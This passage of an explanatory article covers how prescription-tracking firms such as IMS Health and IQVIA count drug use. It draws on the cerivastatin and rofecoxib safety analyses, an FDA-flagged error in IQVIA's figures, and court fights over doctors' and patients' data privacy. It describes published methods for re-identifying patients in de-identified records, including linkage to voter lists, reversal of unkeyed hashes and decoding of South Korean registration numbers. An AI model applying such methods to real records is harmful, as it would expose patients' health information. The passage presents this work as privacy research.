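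Another researcher who doubted the result would also need a subscription. She could then repeat the arithmetic, but only with the same finished estimates. To check whether IQVIA had counted the prescriptions correctly, she would need the pharmacies' reports, which IQVIA's supply contracts prevent it from releasing.

An error in IQVIA's figures for fentanyl, a powerful opioid, shows why this matters. In May 2018 the FDA announced that its scientists had noticed that IQVIA's database now showed fentanyl sales for at least the previous five years as more than 20 per cent lower than it had before (FDA, 2018). If the new figures were right, the old ones had been more than 25 per cent too high. The error was in National Sales Perspectives, IQVIA's estimate of drug sales, not in its prescription count.

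The FDA believed that IQVIA had used the wrong factor to convert units such as patches into kilograms. Suppose each patch contains 4 milligrams of the drug, but the database lists 5. The number of patches would be correct, but the total weight would be 25 per cent too high. A client who looked only at the total weight could not detect the error.

The FDA used the weights when it advised the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) on how much of each controlled drug the country would need the following year. The error had no known effect on the safety or labelling of approved drugs, and the DEA considered many other factors. But the FDA's scientists looked further and found similar problems with other controlled drugs, including oxymorphone and hydrocodone.

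IQVIA replied that it had found the conversion problem before the FDA contacted it and had told clients in April, according to WRAL TechWire's *FDA's serious concerns about IQVIA triggers 4.5% stock drop* (2018). Both accounts may be true, since the FDA noticed the error by comparing IQVIA's older figures with its newer, lower ones. An outsider with only one version could not have made that comparison.

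The FDA doesn't regulate the companies that track prescriptions, and it acknowledged that IQVIA was often the only source for certain data, so it had to ask for changes as a customer. It called on IQVIA to hire an independent auditor, first for the controlled-drug data and then for every IQVIA product the agency used. It also asked the company to be more open about its methods. Four years earlier, the agency had sought a contract that would let FDA staff see how IMS projected prescriptions.

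## What have prescription counts done for drug safety?

Prescription counts have been most useful when a harm was rare, serious and far more common with one drug than with its rivals. The clearest example is cerivastatin, which Bayer launched in the United States in February 1998 as Baycol. It was a statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol and very occasionally causes rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can lead to kidney failure and death.

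By late June 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths from rhabdomyolysis among Americans taking cerivastatin. It had received 42 for the five other statins together, including 19 for lovastatin. These totals understate the difference between cerivastatin and lovastatin, because the FDA had approved lovastatin ten years before cerivastatin and pharmacies had filled about ten times as many prescriptions for it.

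In *Cerivastatin and Reports of Fatal Rhabdomyolysis* (2002), the FDA scientists Staffa, Chang and Green compared the deaths with the number of prescriptions. The figures below are theirs, as reprinted in *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (2004), a review by Psaty, Furberg and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA.

| Statin | Deaths reported | Prescriptions (millions) | Deaths per million prescriptions | Cerivastatin's rate as a multiple of this rate |
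|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin | 6 | 140.360 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Fluvastatin | 0 | 37.392 | 0 | cannot be calculated |
| Lovastatin | 19 | 99.197 | 0.19 | 16 |
| Pravastatin | 3 | 81.364 | 0.04 | 86 |
| Simvastatin | 14 | 116.145 | 0.12 | 26 |
| All five | 42 | 474.458 | 0.09 | 36 |
| Cerivastatin | 31 | 9.815 | 3.16 | – |

Cerivastatin had 31 deaths in 9.815 million prescriptions, or 3.16 per million, compared with 42 in 474.458 million, or 0.09 per million, for the other statins. Its relative reporting rate, its own rate divided by that of the comparison drugs, was therefore about 36. With so few deaths, chance could have moved that figure a good deal, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, which ran from 22 to 58, is alarming.

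It is unclear which company supplied the prescription counts, though IMS Health, a long-standing supplier to the FDA, is a likely candidate. Psaty and colleagues say only that the FDA used "sales data". *ACC/AHA/NHLBI Clinical Advisory on the Use and Safety of Statins* (Pasternak, Smith and colleagues, 2002) describes the figures as prescriptions dispensed since each statin's launch, but does not name a supplier either.

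### Why a ratio of 3 proves little

According to Pasternak and colleagues, the FDA warned that its own analysis showed rates of reporting, not rates of illness, and advised against rigorous comparisons between drugs. Psaty and colleagues agree that ratios of up to 2 or 3 are hard to interpret.

Doctors report some drugs' side effects more readily than others'. Researchers later compared the FDA's reports with hospital cases and estimated that the agency heard about 31 per cent of rhabdomyolysis cases among cerivastatin users, but only about 10 per cent among users of other statins. That difference alone would make one of two equally dangerous drugs look about three times as dangerous as the other. Publicity contributed to the difference. After a letter warned doctors about cerivastatin, the estimated share of its cases that reached the FDA rose from 15 to 35 per cent.

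The patients may differ too. Pasternak and colleagues list advanced age, a small frame, kidney disease and the use of many medicines among the risk factors for muscle damage. If doctors prescribed one statin mainly to frail patients in their eighties and another to healthy fifty-year-olds, the first would have a higher rate of harm even if the drugs were equally safe.

Pack sizes can also distort the comparison. A patient who collects 90 tablets at a time generates a third as many prescriptions as one who collects 30, so a drug that pharmacies mostly sell in large packs will have a higher reporting rate per prescription. The rate also depends on whether the count includes refills. *A Survey of the FDA's AERS Database Regarding Muscle and Tendon Adverse Events* used IMS Health's figures for new prescriptions, or NRx, to compare statins between 2005 and 2011. Suppose two drugs each have 60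 reports and a million new prescriptions, but patients refill the first five times and the second only twice. The drugs have the same reporting rate per new prescription, but the second has twice the rate of the first when refills are included.

New prescriptions may be the better denominator for a harm that occurs soon after a patient starts a drug, while total prescriptions may be better for one that builds up with use. In its 2005 guidance, as GEN summarised it, the FDA recommends that companies using an estimated denominator explain their choice in detail.

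A threefold difference in reporting and a threefold difference in pack size could together make two equally safe drugs appear to differ by a factor of nine. A factor of 36 would require another fourfold distortion in the same direction.

Doctors interpreted smaller ratios cautiously. In the FDA's figures, lovastatin's rate was more than four times atorvastatin's. Pasternak and colleagues still found no clinically important difference among the five statins that remained on sale, and they told doctors to treat those drugs' rates of severe muscle damage as equivalent, but not cerivastatin's.

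### Checking the ratio against patients' records

Twelve of the 31 people who died after taking cerivastatin had also taken gemfibrozil, a fibrate (another type of drug for blood fats) that greatly raises the amount of cerivastatin in the blood. Without those 12 deaths, cerivastatin's rate was still 1.9 deaths per million prescriptions, 10 to 50 times the rates for other statins.

Insurance records follow individual patients, so they can show who takes two drugs together, which a count for each drug cannot. *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004), a study led by the FDA scientist David Graham, used claims from 11 American health plans to follow 252,460 people taking statins or fibrates. It found 24 hospital cases of rhabdomyolysis. Among patients taking a single drug, the rate was 5.34 cases per 10,000 person-years on cerivastatin, about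 12 times the rate of 0.44 on atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin. For patients who combined cerivastatin with a fibrate, the risk was about one in ten per year.

The claims study had a great advantage over the FDA's analysis because it did not depend on doctors sending in reports. Its ratio was lower than 36, which is unsurprising because the study counted hospital admissions rather than deaths and because doctors seem to have reported cerivastatin cases unusually often. But its estimate for cerivastatin alone was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.46 to 13.68 cases, because the study found only two dozen cases in total among a quarter of a million patients.

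Dividing a country's reports by its prescription counts is cruder than the claims study, but it draws on the whole country's use and can give results much sooner. The claims study covered patients who entered it up to June 2001 and was published in December 2004. In 1999, Bayer was already making comparisons based on reports.

Analysts can also look for unusual patterns without counting how much a drug is used. *Muscle toxicity reports in FAERS*, a 2026 analysis of the FDA's adverse event database, used reporting odds ratios, which divide the odds that a report about one drug concerns a particular harm by the same odds for reports about other drugs. The ratio for rhabdomyolysis was about 63 for simvastatin and 23 for atorvastatin, although the two had similar numbers of reports. This method makes it easy to screen thousands of drugs, but the result depends on what else people report. A drug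 that causes few other complaints will have a higher ratio for muscle damage, even if the damage is no more frequent.

### What Bayer knew

Bayer had strong evidence long before it withdrew cerivastatin. The public learned of it because of a damages case in Texas. *Bayer is forced to release documents over withdrawal of cerivastatin* (Marwick, 2003) reported that the company had to release confidential papers in that case. Psaty and colleagues obtained the trial exhibits from the county clerk. All four disclosed that they had been paid experts for people suing Bayer, and they acknowledge that trial exhibits may give an incomplete picture of what a company did.

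The first warning sign was visible without figures on rival drugs. By 28 May 1998, about 100 days after the launch, Bayer had received seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or similar muscle damage. Six came from the United States, and five of those six patients had also taken gemfibrozil. If only 1.5 per cent of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil, the probability of finding that many among the six by chance was about one in 220 million.

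Psaty and colleagues argue that Bayer could have tested the suspected interaction within weeks, in a three-day study. Bayer's own study did not appear in its internal minutes until April 2001. Bayer changed the label in stages, first mentioning the problem in July 1998 but not telling doctors to avoid the combination altogether until December 1999.

By then the company also had evidence that cerivastatin was dangerous on its own. Its safety committee's minutes from that month recorded a rhabdomyolysis rate of 2 to 6 cases per 100,000 patient-years for cerivastatin alone, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 for other statins. In March 2000, company scientists wrote that for patients taking no other such drug, "cerivastatin substantially elevates risk for rhabdomyolysis compared with other statins".

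Bayer's scientists then did much the same calculation that the FDA later published. They used confirmed American cases reported between October 1999 and mid-May 2000, and compared cerivastatin with atorvastatin, which had reached the market at about the same time. Comparing drugs of similar age reduced one common bias, since doctors tend to report more side effects when a drug is new.

| Patients | Cerivastatin cases | Atorvastatin cases | Relative reporting rate |
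|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the statin alone | 25 | 16 | 20 |
| Also taking gemfibrozil | 66 | 1 | 855 |
| All, including those taking a second statin | 94 | 18 | 68 |

The raw counts for patients taking one statin alone, 25 and 16, would have worried almost no one. The ratio of 20 had a confidence interval from 11 to 38. The figure of 855 is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on a single atorvastatin case. It also doesn't measure the risk to a patient taking both drugs. The published rates imply that the scientists divided the 66 cases by all cerivastatin prescriptions, about 2.3 million, rather than by the much smaller number dispensed to gemfibrozil users.

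Psaty and colleagues found no sign in the documents that Bayer had published this analysis or given it to regulators. The company had also decided in August 1999 not to publish a trial of a 1.6 mg dose, in which about 12 per cent of patients had severe rises in an enzyme that signals muscle damage. In July 2000 the FDA approved a 0.8 mg dose, double the previous maximum. More than 60 per cent of the deaths among cerivastatin users were in patients taking that dose.

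Bayer withdrew the drug on 8 August 2001, 17 months after its scientists' report. Its letter to doctors, *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001), gave as one reason that rhabdomyolysis was reported at a higher rate with Baycol than with other statins.

### Should a company judge its own drug?

Psaty and colleagues used the case to argue that someone other than the manufacturer should assess reports of harm. Deciding whether a drug caused an illness takes judgement, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the drug has a reason to demand more proof. Clinical trials already deal with this problem by having an independent safety board, rather than the investigators, decide when to stop. Psaty and colleagues wanted Congress to require and fund similar reviews of drugs on the market, by the FDA or an independent advisory group.

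They also gave an example of reports leading to quick action. Between September 1998 and July 1999, American authorities received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants who had been given a rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended postponing use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. A larger study later confirmed the link.

JAMA editors Fontanarosa, Rennie and DeAngelis (2004) went further in *Postmarketing Surveillance*, calling for drug monitoring to be separated from drug approval, perhaps by creating a new agency. They thought it unreasonable to expect the body that had approved a drug to look for proof that the approval was a mistake.

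The journal invited Bayer to respond in the same issue, which was unusual. Joseph Piorkowski, a doctor and lawyer representing the company, replied that the article repeated one side's position in continuing litigation and contained several errors. He wrote that Bayer had met its disclosure obligations. According to Harder's *Dangerous Practices*, an article in Science News, Piorkowski also argued that Bayer had warned in 1999 against combining cerivastatin with a fibrate. He said the best analysis available while the drug was on sale, an unpublished company study, suggested that only patients taking both drugs were in danger.

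Bayer also submitted an article by Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania, who had been an expert for the defence. Strom argued that doctors' reports are too piecemeal to compare drugs reliably, and that Bayer acted promptly once rigorous studies had established the risk. He called the episode "a clear example of how the system should work". But he too accepted that asking companies to monitor their own drugs creates a conflict of interest.

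Bayer's case is weak on several points. The company's study of insurance-type records could not provide much reassurance. According to Psaty and colleagues, it looked at muscle disease in general rather than rhabdomyolysis, did not identify deaths, and had too few cases to detect a real difference between statins. Their rejoinder, reprinted in the campaign group CBG Network's *Bayer Held Back on Drug Dangers* (2004), says Piorkowski also objected that Bayer could not use reports about other companies' products. But Bayer's safety committee had already compared cerivastatin with rivals in December 1999, using data obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and Bayer's withdrawal letter relied on the same type of comparison.

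Strom's objection deserves more weight, because he is right about most comparisons based on reports, but it is less persuasive for a ratio of 20 with a lower limit of 11. Patients also had five other statins available, so a company or regulator could reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a drug with no substitute.

Independence alone would not have been enough. The FDA held reports on all the statins and could buy prescription counts, yet its scientists published their comparison six months after the drug had left the market. Psaty and colleagues blame the delay partly on a lack of funding. Drug companies' fees paid for faster approvals, but the law at the time barred the agency from spending them on monitoring drugs after approval, and Congress provided no extra funds for that work.

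People suing Bayer later had trouble using such comparisons in court. According to Bexis, who writes a law blog from the defence side, a federal judge in *In Re Baycol Products Litigation* excluded all expert opinion comparing Baycol's safety with that of competing drugs in 2007. A regulator may act on a well-founded suspicion that a drug is unsafe, but a plaintiff has to prove that it caused an injury.

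### Estimating the toll of rofecoxib

Prescription counts served a different purpose in the case of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and withdrew in September 2004. Rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are so common that when an elderly patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller, let alone report it. Dividing the number of reports by the number of prescriptions would therefore have revealed little.

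Trials and patients' records revealed rofecoxib's heart risk instead. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on high-dose rofecoxib had five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. It was unclear at first whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Graham and researchers at the health plan Kaiser Permanente then studied 1.4 million Californians who had taken painkillers of this general type. In early 2005 they reported that the odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were 1.59 times as high for rofecoxib users as for users of a similar drug, celecoxib, and 3.58 times as high for those taking more than 25 mg of rofecoxib a day.

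The team then used IMS Health's National Prescription Audit to estimate how many Americans the drug had harmed. Pharmacies had dispensed about 106.7 million prescriptions for rofecoxib between 1999 and September 2004, 17.6 per cent of them for the high dose. The researchers took the increase in heart attack risk from two of Merck's trials, which was fivefold at the high dose and twofold at the standard dose. Other studies suggested that similar patients not taking rofecoxib would have 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. Combining these figures, they estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

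The team had to assume how long each prescription lasted to convert prescriptions into years of treatment. Their result implies about 25 days. If the average was 30 days, the same method gives roughly 106,000 to 168,000 cases. The estimate depends even more on the assumed risks. Replacing the trial figures with the team's own results from California, which compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, lowers the range to about 48,000 to 77,000.

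The prescription total was probably the most reliable number in the calculation. It let researchers estimate the nationwide scale of a harm that other research had already found, whereas the Kaiser study included only 26,748 people who had taken rofecoxib.

### When two measures of use disagree

The denominator can be uncertain even when every record is accurate. FDA staff noticed this when they studied intravenous iron, which clinics infuse to treat anaemia. The products' market shares in insurance claims from Sentinel, the agency's network for querying health plans' records, differed from their shares in manufacturers' national sales data.

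To find out why, the FDA compared claims with sales for six drug classes from 2011 to 2015. Three were ordinary tablets (statins and two types of blood-pressure drug). The other three were intravenous iron and two classes that patients usually receive by injection or infusion. The Sentinel Initiative's summary, *Statins, Tumor Necrosis Factor (TNF) Alpha Inhibitors, Granulocyte Colony Stimulating Factors*, reports that agreement between the two sources varied with how staff measured use, partly because of the products' characteristics.

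In an invented example, a clinic gives 100 patients one vial each of product A and another 100 patients five vials each of product B. Each product has half the patients, but B has 83 per cent of the vials. If ten patients in each group have a bad reaction, the products are equally risky per patient, but A appears five times as risky per vial. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor choosing between the products would want the risk per patient.

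The FDA concluded that its staff should compare several measures and choose the one that fits how patients use a product. Tablet use is easier to measure, because a prescription usually covers a recognisable period of treatment. Cerivastatin was a relatively easy case because it and the drugs the FDA compared it with were all daily tablets.

### Opioids

The FDA has also used prescription data to track how much of a risky drug Americans take. Gaffney reported in 2014 that the agency's drug-safety epidemiologists had used such data to draw attention to the growing use of opioids, and that this work had shaped FDA policy. For addictive painkillers, a rapid rise in use can be worrying even before anyone has calculated a rate of harm.

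Data on where opioid prescriptions were rising fastest would be useful both to an FDA official worried about excessive prescribing and to an opioid company's sales manager hoping for more prescriptions. With data on individual prescribers from the same pharmacies, the manager could send a representative to the doctors who prescribed the most.

No one could tell from the number of prescriptions how many patients were in less pain, how many had become addicted or how many had died. That information had to come from medical records, surveys and death certificates. Researchers could then divide by the prescription count to calculate rates of harm, but collecting the count did not oblige anyone to respond to the harm.

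## Whose privacy was at stake, and how well was it protected?

Pharmacy records contain information about both patients and doctors, and American tracking companies treat the two very differently. They replace a patient's name with a code, because her prescriptions might reveal that she has HIV or depression, but they sell a doctor's prescribing records under his own name, because drug makers want to know whom to visit. Three states tried to give doctors some control over these sales, until the Supreme Court struck down one of their laws. Patients have had to rely on the codes and other precautions to stay anonymous.

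### How drug makers use a doctor's record

Pharmacies' records identify the prescriber by a number, such as a state licence number. Tracking companies match the number to a name using the Masterfile, the American Medical Association's directory of doctors, which also covers non-members. Drug makers have been able to buy records on individual doctors since 1989.

Suppose a doctor writes 40 prescriptions a month for one company's blood-pressure tablet and two for its rival's. The rival's sales representative can see this before she visits. She can bring free samples and a comparison of the two drugs, then check the data over the next few months to see whether he has switched. Her employer may use the same data to calculate her bonus.

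The industry calls these visits detailing. According to the Congressional Research Service, they cost so much that manufacturers make them only for expensive brand-name drugs. Some doctors found the better-targeted visits useful, while others considered sharing their records without their consent an invasion of privacy. In an AMA survey, two-thirds of doctors opposed giving the data to sales representatives.

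State governments also worried about drug spending. If detailing persuades doctors to prescribe brand-name drugs where a cheap generic would do, patients, insurers and public health programmes pay more. Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont therefore restricted the use of prescriber-level data in marketing, and the data companies challenged all three laws as violations of free speech.

| State | What the law restricted | Decision of the federal appeals court |
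|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Selling records that identify a doctor for commercial purposes | Upheld, 2008 |
| Maine | Selling such records for marketing, if the doctor had asked the state for confidentiality | Upheld, 2010 |
| Vermont | Selling or using such records for marketing, unless the doctor had consented | Struck down, 2010 |

The appeals court that heard the New Hampshire and Maine cases reasoned that prescriber-level data had become a commodity like beef jerky, so a state could regulate its sale without restricting speech. Even if the sale was speech, the court thought containing health costs justified the restriction.

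A different court heard the Vermont case and held that even dry information is speech. It also objected to how indirectly the law was meant to save money. Vermont had restricted the information available to companies, hoping that their visits to doctors would become less persuasive, doctors would choose more generics and costs would fall. It had not limited what doctors could prescribe or what companies could tell them.

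### Sorrell v. IMS Health

The Supreme Court took the Vermont case to settle the disagreement, and on 23 June 2011 it struck down the law by six votes to three. The law barred pharmacies and insurers from selling prescriber-level data, or letting anyone use it for marketing, without the doctor's consent. It also barred drug makers from using the data in their marketing.

The law still let pharmacies and insurers share the data for health research, managing patients' care and processing insurance claims. Vermont itself could use the data in a state programme that encouraged doctors to consider generics. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, concluded that the law singled out marketing as a type of speech and drug companies as a group of speakers, and therefore called for "heightened judicial scrutiny".

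These exceptions badly weakened Vermont's privacy argument. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Court was willing to assume that doctors have an interest in keeping their prescribing confidential, but found that the law "is not drawn to serve that interest". If a doctor refused consent, sales representatives couldn't see his record, but researchers, insurers and the state still could. Kennedy called this a "contrived choice", because doctors could have some privacy only on terms that favoured the speakers Vermont agreed with.

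Vermont argued that the law was even-handed because it banned all sales without consent, not just sales for marketing. The Court replied that the exceptions were still too broad. It also rejected the argument about costs. Kennedy wrote that if detailing changes what doctors prescribe, it does so because doctors find it persuasive, and that a state may not suppress speech for being persuasive. Vermont could run its own campaign for generics instead.

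Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)*, he saw the law as ordinary business regulation that did only modest harm to commercial speech. He thought Vermont had good evidence that the law would protect public health, and he accepted the state's interest in doctors' privacy. Breyer pointed out that the data came from records the government required pharmacies to keep. The Court had never held that the First Amendment prevents a government from restricting the use of such information. He feared that companies would challenge many routine regulations on the same grounds.

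The majority was right that the law gave doctors little privacy, but its reasoning makes it harder to keep data available for safety research while restricting its use in sales. The appeals court in the Vermont case had suggested that a state might protect doctors' privacy by banning the collection of their data for any purpose, or by allowing its use only in "rare and compelling circumstances". A stricter law might therefore survive even though Vermont's more selective one failed. A law that opened AI usage data to safety researchers but closed it to marketers might face the same objection.

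A strict ban on selling doctors' names would have protected their privacy and still allowed the comparisons of cerivastatin with other statins, which needed the number of prescriptions for each drug but not the names of the doctors who wrote them. The ban would have made some other work harder, such as finding the clinics that prescribe unusually large amounts of opioids.

### Letting doctors opt out

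Since 2006, the AMA has offered an alternative to legislation by letting doctors ask it to keep their prescribing data from sales representatives. The AMA has a financial interest in this arrangement because it licenses the Masterfile for money. IMS Health employees and AMA staff wrote in a joint article that legislators would turn their attention elsewhere if companies policed their own sales forces.

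In its early form, the opt-out hid a doctor's record only from representatives and their immediate supervisors. The drug maker's head office could still study the record and use it to plan marketing. Representatives could still learn that a doctor was, for example, among the top 10 per cent of prescribers of antidepressants. A request could take six months to come into force and expired after three years.

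Few doctors opted out. By January 2008 almost 12,000 had signed up for the programme, about 1.5 per cent of the 800,000 in practice. In a poll of 210 doctors soon after the launch, only 18 per cent had heard of the programme but 53 per cent were interested in joining, so the low enrolment does not show that the other doctors were content. Most of those who opted out prescribed relatively little, so companies had less reason to visit them.

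California's privacy law has since given doctors there a stronger remedy. IQVIA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Notice* explains that when a doctor exercises rights under the law, the request applies to every company that licenses the Masterfile, including IQVIA itself and most drug makers operating in the United States. A tracking company can comply by masking the doctor, which means counting the prescription in its totals but removing the details that identify who wrote it. Masking makes the data less useful to a sales manager but doesn't affect a national count. It may offer less protection to the only kidney specialist in a small town, since a local sales representative could probably guess who wrote the prescriptions.

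### Do patients have a say once their names are gone?

An English court considered this question in a case brought by Source Informatics, part of the IMS Health group. Source wanted to help drug companies target family doctors. According to SCL's *Processing Anonymous Data*, it gave pharmacists software that copied prescription details but nothing that identified the patient, and it paid them for the data. The Department of Health advised that sharing even anonymous data in this way breached patients' confidence unless the patient or doctor agreed.

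In 1999 a High Court judge sided with the department, as The Independent reported. The Court of Appeal overturned his ruling on 21 December that year. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), the court reasoned that the law of confidence protects a person's privacy. It held that patients do not own the prescription form or the information on it, and have no right to control how others use that information as long as their privacy is not at risk. The court found the department's arguments "not merely unconvincing but wholly unreal", according to Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence*.

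The appeal also had support from outside the drug industry. *Court sanctions use of anonymised patient data* (Richards, 2000), published in the BMJ, lists the Medical Research Council and the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, among those behind the challenge. Researchers had good reason to join, because the department's view would have required consent for medical research using anonymous data as well as for marketing. In April 2000 a health minister told Parliament that "effectively anonymised" data were no longer confidential and that the government had no plans to legislate on the matter (Hansard, 2000).

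The English ruling differed from the American one. The US Supreme Court considered whether Vermont could stop companies from sharing information about doctors, while the English court considered whether pharmacists owed patients a duty not to share it. The English ruling didn't settle what data protection law required.

A patient may object to a use of her records even if nobody can identify her. She might be happy for her prescription to help a safety researcher but not to help a company sell her doctor a more expensive drug. Under the English ruling, the law of confidence does not let her allow one use and refuse the other. Her only protection is the quality of the anonymisation, and the minister's word "effectively" does not specify how to judge that quality.

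### The American test for anonymity

In the United States, the main rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 federal law. They let pharmacies sell patients' records without consent once the records are de-identified. The Century Foundation's *Strengthening Protection of Patient Medical Data* notes that few patients know this is allowed.

A seller can meet the standard in two ways. Under the "Safe Harbor" method, the seller removes 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most location details below state level, and any other unique code. Alternatively, a qualified statistician can certify that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small". The rules do not define "very small", and nobody has to publish the statistician's reasoning.

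IMS Health used the statistician's method. Its records contained the full date of each prescription, the location of the pharmacy and a code for each patient, none of which Safe Harbor would allow. The code let IMS link a patient's prescriptions over time, but a series covering several years is much more distinctive than a single prescription.

A count of national sales poses far less risk to privacy because the published number contains no individual records, but the company making the count still has to hold those records.

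### How many patients could someone identify?

In 2003 a large American drug company commissioned an estimate of this risk. *Patient Identifiability in Pharmaceutical Marketing Data*, by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, describes the results, which covered nine states, including California, New York and Texas. The records contained the drug, dose, refills, diagnosis and date, but no names or addresses. The analysis inferred each patient's approximate location from the pharmacy's.

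The analysis linked the records to names in two steps. For example, a record might show that someone near a particular pharmacy had a rare cancer and took a certain drug for it. An analyst could look in hospital discharge data for a patient with the same illness in the same area, and might find that patient's date of birth and sex. She could then search the voter list for someone in that area with the same date of birth and sex.

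By this method, 2.3 per cent of people were uniquely identifiable, or 6.1 per cent including those whom the analysis could narrow down to one of two names. Sweeney put the corresponding risk for Safe Harbor data at about 0.04 per cent. In a population of a million, 23,000 people would be uniquely identifiable from the marketing data and about 400 from Safe Harbor data. These figures are averages, and the risk varied a lot between states. In some, the marketing data carried less risk than Safe Harbor data.

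The results became part of the dispute over Vermont's law. Khaled El Emam, a health data specialist at the University of Ottawa, and the law professor Jane Yakowitz filed a brief supporting IMS Health, arguing that properly de-identified data posed very little risk and that an attack like Sweeney's would require complex modelling and advanced skills. They cited a government-backed test in which a team tried to match about 15,000 de-identified patient records to commercial databases and found only two correct matches, a rate of about 0.013 per cent.

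Sweeney replied in *Patient Privacy Risks in U.S. Supreme Court Case Sorrell v. IMS Health*, which quotes the brief at length. The records in that test had no dates, patient codes or full postcodes, so the result showed that a stricter standard worked but did not show that IMS's data were safe. Sweeney added that it didn't matter whether most people had the skills to identify a patient, because others could learn or automate the method. A marketer might not need accurate results, since it could be worth sending advertisements to everyone on a list even if only one in 50 names was a real patient.

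Her first point is persuasive, but it does not prove that 2.3 per cent of the patients in IMS's files were identifiable. Her analysis used patients' diagnoses, which her reply does not list among IMS's data, but it lacked the patient's age and sex and the doctor's name, which IMS did have. The brief also quoted the statistician Michael Stoto, who had been unable to establish the "validity or reliability" of the matching methods. Sweeney answered that he was writing when the approach was new and that many companies had since used it, but commercial use does not show that the matches were correct. Her reply gave no example of anyone identifying a patient from IMS's American records.

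In *The Illusory Privacy Problem in Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), Yakowitz and Barth-Jones thought the press had exaggerated the danger. They stressed that the records revealed little about patients beyond details such as age and sex. They also warned that treating anonymous data like identifiable data would be "nothing short of disastrous" for medical research, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data* (2011). Sweeney agreed that de-identified data protect patients better than identified data, but she thought one well-publicised failure could turn the public against sharing data at all, including for research.

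More seriously, nobody outside IMS could settle the argument. According to Sweeney, the company assessed its own methods and published neither their details nor its analysis. HIPAA also did nothing to deter buyers from trying to identify patients, because its penalties do not apply to data that have already met its de-identification standard.

Sweeney proposed a more definite test, which she had licensed to a company called Privacert. Under this test, a dataset could include exact dates or postcodes as long as it made no more people identifiable than Safe Harbor data would. By her account, Quintiles, which later merged with IMS Health, was the first company to use a version of the test. The test would at least define "very small" numerically, although someone independent would still need to check the calculation.

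### When the code gives away the name

The patient codes were also disputed. Verispan, a competitor of IMS, had testified that it created its codes with MD5, a hash function that turns text into a code that is hard to reverse. Sweeney's reply attributes the same method to IMS. In 2008 a US government security team had called MD5 "cryptographically broken and unsuitable for further use".

That warning concerned attacks in which someone creates two inputs with the same code. These can help a forger, but they do not reveal the name behind a code. Sweeney also described a simpler attack that would work even with a perfect hash function. Anyone who can use the function can run a long list of names through it and look for the resulting codes in the data. To prevent this, a company has to add a secret key to the calculation and make sure nobody who has the data also has the key.

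South Korea is a clearer example of failure. Every resident has a 13-digit registration number, which people use for banking, employment and medical care. The number encodes a person's date of birth, sex and place of birth. Its last digit is a check digit, calculated from the other twelve to catch typing errors.

In *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data*, Sweeney and Yoo examined 23,163 encrypted numbers from the prescription records of people who had died. The encryption replaced each digit with a letter, using one set of letters for odd positions and another for even ones. A birth date of 4 May 1964, written as 640504, became "fljkjl".

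They first broke the code by reasoning, with the help of an ordinary spreadsheet. The third digit of a registration number is the first digit of the birth month, so it can only be 0 or 1. In the data, only the letters j and a appeared in that position. Nine different letters followed j, matching the months from January to September, and three followed a, matching October to December, so j had to be 0 and a had to be 1. Similar deductions about days, sex and check digits gave them the rest of the code.

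Their other method ignored what the digits meant. A computer tested substitutions and discarded any that made the check digit wrong in even one number. After 16 rounds ten remained, and only one of those used all the digits. It matched the table they had worked out by reasoning.

The table decoded all 23,163 numbers. The check digit was correct in all but two. One belonged to a foreigner and followed different rules, and the other seemed to be an error in the records. Sweeney and Yoo left both out of the computer search. Thieves had already stolen the names and registration numbers of 35 million South Koreans from an internet company in 2011, and anyone with that list could have matched many of the decoded numbers to names.

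Sweeney and Yoo only presumed that their data resembled what IMS Health received in South Korea, but evidence from a criminal case supports that presumption. A lawyer's commentary on the judgment, *처방정보의 비식별화를 통한 제3자 제공과 관련한 형사판결 검토* (Park, 2020), describes the same system, which used different letters for odd and even positions and added some random letters at the ends.

### The Korean court cases

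The Korea Pharmaceutical Information Center, a foundation, supplied free software to nearly half of the country's pharmacies. In December 2010 it agreed to share prescription data with IMS Health Korea. A month later it updated the software so that each pharmacy automatically sent records to the centre, which passed them on to IMS. The records initially included doctors' real names and licence numbers, which the centre began encrypting only in February 2012. The centre disguised patients' identities in three ways over the next four years.

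| Period | How the centre disguised each patient |
|---|---|
| January 2011 to June 2014 | Replaced the digits of the registration number with letters |
| June to September 2014 | Applied a strong hash function, SHA-512, to the registration number |
| October 2014 to January 2015 | Applied SHA-512 to the patient's name, date of birth and sex |

The centre adopted the hash function after the government told it that the letter code was too weak. But it also gave IMS a table that matched each new code to the old one, and did the same when it changed the system again. The tables presumably let IMS keep following the same patients. They also let anyone who could break the original letter code identify patients in the later data, so the stronger method added almost no protection.

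In July 2015 South Korean prosecutors charged 24 people over the sale of medical data from this and other sources. The records covered about 43 million people, nearly 90 per cent of the population, according to press reports collected by the blogger Dissent (2015) in *43 million South Koreans had their medical information leaked*. IMS had reportedly made 7 billion won, about $6 million, by selling reports based on the data to drug companies there.

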